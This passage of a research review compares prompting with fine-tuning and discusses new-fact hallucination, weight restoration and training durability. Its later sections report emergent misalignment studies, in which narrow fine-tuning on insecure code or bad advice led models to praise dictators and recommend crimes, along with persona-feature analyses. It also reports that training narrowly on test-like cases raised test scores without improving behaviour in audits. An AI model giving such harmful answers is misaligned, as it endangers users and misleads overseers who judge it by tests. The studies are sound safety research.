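Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using a dataset of 4,000 high-quality pairs. On first answers, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, but fine-tuning continued to improve.

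The methods differed more on follow-up questions. All the examples were single exchanges, so follow-ups were new to both. With more examples, the fine-tuned models got better at follow-ups, while the prompted models got worse and eventually scored below the base model with no examples. In this test, changing the weights generalised better than putting the same data in the prompt. Prompting can handle follow-ups if the examples include them, since adding a second exchange to each URIAL example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

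In a last experiment, Zhao and colleagues took the pairing out of the prompt. The table gives scores for first answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral, 3 examples | Llama 3.1, 3 examples | Mistral, 6 examples | Llama 3.1, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
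| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |

With three examples, the answers alone gave more than 80% of the gain from full pairs, much as in response-only training, but with six they gave only about half. The six-example comparison is a little unfair to the answers alone, because Zhao and colleagues chose the three extra examples by how much they raised the MT-Bench score when used as full pairs. Mismatched pairs did worse than no examples, so the models do use the pairing when it is there, but they don't need it to give a reasonable answer.

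### Instruction data in pre-training corpora

Instruction data in pre-training could also explain all of these results. As the first section noted, base models may have trained on such data, and recent web text also contains conversations with chatbots. If so, deleting the instructions from 1,000 further examples would remove very little of the instruction data the model had seen.

Lambert describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Some models improved on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, which should happen only if the base model had already trained on closely related data. He calls such contamination a substantial confounding variable in early work on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Several experiments in earlier sections, including the one that trained 13 numbers, used those models.

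An and colleagues argue that their base models cannot have trained on much text in their chat format, since nearly all the answers the models gave before tuning were unacceptable. This argument is weak because a model could have trained on many instructions in some other format and need only a few responses to apply what it learned to the new format.

OLMo-7B is a better control because its pre-training corpus is public. Its developers did not deliberately include instruction data, which is why Hewitt and colleagues chose it. Its response-only version won 43.7% of comparisons, as many as Llama's, and training on four of the five narrow tasks also improved it. An and colleagues' response-only OLMo model won 37%, against an average of 40% for Gemma-2-9B. But the OLMo model refused 68% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 97% after training on pairs. So the main result doesn't require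 deliberately including instruction data in pre-training. OLMo's win rates can't show how much such data would help, because each model is compared with a tuned version of itself, and OLMo's tuned version is weaker than Llama's.

The other experiments do less to rule out the possibility that the base model saw instruction-response data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested their three rules only on Llama-2-7B, and the comparisons of URIAL with tuned models all used base models whose corpora are not public. The early checkpoints that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used provide a safer test, and short programs, mostly prompts, still raised those checkpoints' scores a great deal.

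Even an open corpus contains natural questions and answers, such as the trivia pages mentioned by Sanh and colleagues and the Stack Exchange threads mentioned by An and colleagues. Learning from these pages would not undermine the standard argument, since they are an ordinary part of pre-training. But it would mean that the model learns the mapping from instructions to responses from many natural examples, not from general skill with language.

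In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913, which contains no chatbot transcripts, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 instruction-response pairs modelled on LIMA. Each response used only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words. Claude wrote the instructions, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues report that their tuned models perform comparably to other historical models whose training relied on modern language models. A small instruction dataset can therefore work without chatbot transcripts in the pre-training corpus, at least by the modest standard of these models. Because the experiment used instruction-response pairs, it does not test whether training on responses alone would be enough.

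A cleaner test could use *talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model that *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes as pre-trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The *talkie 13b* model page from talkie-lm also lists a modern model with the same architecture and training compute. Training both on responses alone would show how much modern web text contributes. However, neither *talkie*'s corpus nor the one used by Luo and colleagues would be free of the confound. Luo and colleagues note that *talkie* can name the US president of 1936, so its training data must include some later text. Their own corpus includes court proceedings, parliamentary debates and printed dialogues, which contain people answering questions.

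## Missing knowledge and unwanted side effects

Training on responses alone relies on the base model already giving higher probability to answers that fit the instruction. It does not do this when the answer depends on a fact it never learned, so the standard account should be weakest for examples that contain new facts. The account also fails if a small change to the weights has unintended effects on the model's behaviour.

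### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first checked which answers the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They used these 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four groups.

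| Group | The base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. None of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training. They treat a fall in test accuracy as a sign of hallucination, meaning that the model states false facts as if they were true.

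The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. By 50 passes the model had memorised every example, and its accuracy was lower when the dataset contained more unknown facts.

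A simple formula fits the results well (*R*² = 0.86):

$$\text{test accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the dataset, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.4 = 40.1% when the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned the rest. The measured scores for this mixture were 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes. The predictions are too low at both points, but the predicted drop of 3.7 points is close to the measured drop of 4.2.

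Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one group of facts at a time. Each cell below shows the score at the best stopping point, followed by the score after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% / 40.0% | 98.7% / 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% / 43.2% | 98.4% / 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% / 35.4% | 95.0% / 73.5% |
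| Unknown | 37.5% / 25.8% | 95.6% / 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the fine-tuned model got wrong 44% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to answer even when it lacks the knowledge to do so. As evidence, they replaced the answers to unknown questions in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know". The model then declined many test questions, but its accuracy on those it answered was 61.8% at both stopping points, so long training alone does not explain the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a more mechanical explanation from Sun and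 colleagues. They found that after a model learns new facts, it gives the names in those facts a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

The results support the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that concerns knowledge, since the model learned new facts slowly and with unwanted side effects. They count against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only format, because training on maybe-known facts gave better results than training on highly known ones, even though all four groups of facts had the same format. The evidence comes from one model and very short answers.

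New facts can also enter a model through continued pre-training, as in Cao and colleagues' experiment with a document on an unfamiliar subject.

### Wrong answers that work better than right ones

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tried to separate learning facts from learning how to respond. They took multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, and used prompts with worked examples to find out how each base model would answer them. They then built three training sets of equal size:

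- The harmonious set has questions the base model gets right, with the correct answers.
- The incompatible set has questions the base model gets wrong, with the correct answers.
- The self-aligning set has the same questions as the incompatible set, but with the base model's own wrong answers.

They mixed each set with an equal amount of general instruction data and fine-tuned three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. The table shows the average advantage over training on the incompatible set, in percentage points.

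| Test questions | Harmonious | Self-aligning |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | +11.3 | +5.3 |
| Same field, different dataset | +14.6 | +9.8 |
| Different fields | +14.6 | +7.0 |

The harmonious set's advantage may partly reflect easier questions. The self-aligning result is harder to dismiss, because that set has the same questions as the incompatible set but only wrong answers. On history questions from a different dataset, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% after training on its own wrong answers and 29.4% after training on the correct ones. Ren and colleagues also added the relevant facts to the incompatible set's prompts, so that the model could read them instead of storing them, and average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 42.8%.

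The best results usually came from mixing the incompatible and self-aligning sets, so agreement with the base model was not all that mattered. Ren and colleagues conclude that good instruction fine-tuning keeps the model's knowledge the same. In Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned models that ranked the answer options more like the base model tended to score higher, but in Llama 2 7B the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

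KL divergence complicates this conclusion. Self-aligning training moved the two smaller Llama models' answer probabilities further from the base model's (0.93 and 0.68) than incompatible training did (0.51 and 0.34), yet it gave higher accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons. The change's effect on the answers apparently mattered more here than its size. Ren and colleagues suggest that training a model only on its own answers makes it overconfident in them. This raises the divergence, but a model can become more confident in an answer without changing which answer it prefers.

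### Putting weights back

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places. They sorted the training facts by how often the base model could already complete them correctly. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models trained on 240.

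That figure seems to compare training on 1,920 unknown facts with training on 240 partly known ones. For unknown facts alone, Llama 3 8B lost about 9 points. Each run made one pass through its data, so the run on the larger dataset also took eight times as many training steps.

Ye and colleagues then reset some of the fine-tuned models' weights to their pre-trained values, starting with those that had changed at the highest rate. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on new questions about the same topics.

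| Weights restored | 240 unknown facts | 1,920 unknown facts | 1,920 facts known 25–50% of the time | 1,920 facts known over 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| 10% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 61.7% | 58.2% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Restoring 20% of the weights to their pre-trained values recovered nearly all the accuracy the model had lost by training on 1,920 unknown facts instead of 240. It also raised accuracy on topics outside the training data from 49.4% to 54.5%. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy on the training questions improved too, so the discarded changes were not helping the model fit its training data.

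This is some of the most direct evidence that staying closer to the base model can help. When part of a trained model's movement is undone, the versions nearer the start do better on new questions. Ye and colleagues calculate that restoring 20% of the weights to their pre-trained values undoes about 92% of the total change. But their phrase "rate of change" suggests that they measure each change relative to the weight's original size. If so, weights that started near zero dominate the total, and the reduction in distance could be much smaller than 92%.

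Restoring weights can also lower accuracy. For a model trained on 240 well-known facts, restoring 20% of the weights reduced accuracy from 54.0% to 46.5%. Restoring 60% left less than 2% of the total change, which made each model nearly identical to the base model, and brought every model's accuracy close to zero. Since the base model knows many of these facts, the restored models probably no longer answered in the expected form. The few changes that earlier restorations left in place seem to have enabled the models to respond.

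### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also have side effects that are harder to predict than forgotten facts because they are unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

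Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o that never had safety training changed in much the same way, so loss of safety training does not explain the effect.

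Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that four open-weight models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions after training on subtly harmful advice. After training on good advice in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.5%.

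It is less clear how often ordinary human writing causes the problem. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on web pages about villains and domination did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment from human-written data only when the model also became somewhat incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got broad misalignment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions online. The lowest-rated answers had a larger effect, but even the highest-rated ones caused some misalignment, so bad advice may not be the only cause.

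Training very few parameters can cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe 2025 experiments in which Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix, and also in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Turner and colleagues found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Rank does not limit the size of an update, so the rank-1 result shows only that the update can be simple, not that it is small.

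### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activations down into simpler features. One feature responds most strongly to text in the voice of morally questionable characters. It became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

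One hypothesis is that pre-training gives a model features for many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on harmful answers then makes the feature for a bad character more active, because this raises the probability of those answers. The same feature also affects answers on every other subject.

Staying close to the starting weights can cause fine-tuning to spill over into unrelated behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose two weights determine how harmful a model's advice is, a general weight *g* and a medical weight *s*. The harmfulness score is 2*g* + *s* on medical questions and 2*g* on all others. Both weights start at 0, and fitting the training data requires a score of 5 on medical questions. Setting *g* = 0 and *s* = 5 would achieve this and leave other advice unchanged, but that solution is a distance of 5 from the start. Gradient descent instead stops at the nearest solution,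 *g* = 2 and *s* = 1, which is only 2.2 away but raises the score on other questions to 4.

Experiments on real models also suggest that the general solution is the easier one. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2026 using measures of efficiency and stability. Soligo and colleagues added a KL-divergence term to the training loss to find solutions that avoided broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution without such a term by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run had clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. They varied only the schedule, so a narrow solution might be easy to find another way.

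Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, with the speaker described beforehand as reckless in one run and careful in the other. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar for four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed or added these directions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
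|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with these directions removed from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with these directions added at the highest strength that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

Fine-tuning evidently uses something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have lost the ability to represent any bad character. Fine-tuning also started from an instruct model, so the directions could come from either pre-training or later training.

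The size of the weight change was again a poor guide to its effect. Only 0.3% of the change lay along these directions, and subtracting that part afterwards did not make the model less misaligned. Nadaf's explanation is that the subtraction did not isolate how the weights produce the behaviour.

### Doubts about emergent misalignment

Nadaf's training runs did not reproduce one of Betley and colleagues' central findings, that fine-tuning on insecure code causes more misalignment than fine-tuning on the same code with an educational framing. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the educational version. The expected difference did appear in the gradients, where the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, slightly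 more than the first step on the educational version. But once Nadaf adjusted for the size of the gradients, a step on ordinary, harmless chat had a stronger effect than either. Overlap between gradients is therefore very common and does not by itself predict which data will make a model misaligned.

The effect also seems easy to reverse, though researchers disagree about how easy. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, a different field from the original training, cut the score to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the model recovered after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers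 were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

Rao and colleagues tested one model, mostly on one subject, so their result does not overturn those from GPT-4o, but it shows that a superficial property of the training answers can change the outcome. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned misaligned models partly share the attention heads involved in the misalignment, which suggests a common mechanism.

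### Equal accuracy, unequal durability

A model can also look unharmed after fine-tuning but lose an ability in the next round of training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Three versions had the same number of training steps. The drilled version repeated a few hundred solutions about eight times each, the once-trained version used many solutions once each, and the fresh-solution version repeated the drilled version's problems with a new solution each time.

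Sheikh then continued training the same adapters on everyday instructions. The ordinary stage was one pass through 8,544 of them, and the harsher stage was 20 steps at three times the learning rate.

| Version | Problems | Accuracy after reasoning training | After the ordinary stage | After the harsher stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
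| Fresh-solution | 579 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The three versions were about equally accurate before the new training, and only the drilled one lost accuracy. The fresh-solution version was trained on the same few problems just as often as the drilled one, so repeating the same texts must have caused the loss.

The fragile adapters had moved further from the base model than the robust ones. Of 18 adapters, those drilled for about eight passes had changed the weights by 2.0% to 2.8% and lost 12 to 62 points in the harsher stage. All but one of the others had changed them by at most 1.2% and lost no more than 1.7 points. The exception, drilled for five passes, had changed them by 1.35% and lost 9.5 points. Among the drilled adapters, however, a larger change did not mean a larger loss.

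The change in outputs did not explain the fragility either. Sheikh trained another version on solutions that mostly used the words the base model was most likely to produce. Its outputs differed from the base model's about three-quarters as much as the drilled version's did, but it lost almost nothing in the later stages.

Two models at the same distance from the base model can respond differently to further training. Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the base weights and started a new adapter on top. The merge did not change the model's weights or its distance from the base model, but the merged model scored 96.2% after the ordinary stage, compared with 86.0% without the merge.

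The likely reason is that LoRA multiplies two matrices, so the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. If each were a single number, raising one by 0.1 would change the product by 0.1 when the other is 1, and by 0.2 when the other is 2. Drilling makes the numbers in the matrices larger, so the same later training moves the drilled weights about 1.6 times as far. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when both models were merged, the drilled model still fell to 86.4% in the harsher stage, while the once-trained model scored 95.1%.

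The later training had suppressed the drilled model's mathematical ability from pre-training without erasing it. After the harsher stage, five steps of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap with the once-trained model. Twenty steps on examples that showed how to reason but contained almost no mathematics worked equally well.

A skill that the base model lacked was less durable. Sheikh trained the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit, which the base model could do only 0.2% of the time. The once-trained version reached 66.3% and the drilled version 37.9%, but the harsher stage eliminated the skill in all three versions. This result comes from a single artificial task, but it fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works better at drawing on existing knowledge than at adding to it.

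### How far good behaviour carries over

Emergent misalignment is the unintended spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to other situations. Developers would like good behaviour to spread as readily, but Anthropic's published results on whether it does are mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments with older models of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. After they trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct fell almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing such a choice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why, also helped, as did training on fiction about well-behaved AIs.

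Kutasov and colleagues found that the most direct approach, training on situations resembling the test, generalised least. It improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have overestimated what the training had achieved.

Jack Lindsey is less hopeful about alignment training in general in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment summarizes a team's experience, so it cannot be compared numerically with Kutasov and colleagues' results. The two are compatible if most alignment training resembles the direct approach, which improved behaviour only on cases like those in the training data.

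The content of the examples may explain some of the difference. Advice about a dilemma includes reasons, and those reasons can apply to very different situations. Only one of Betley and colleagues' two sets of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, though the sets differed mainly in the purpose they implied. This explanation is tentative because Nadaf failed to reproduce that contrast in a smaller model.
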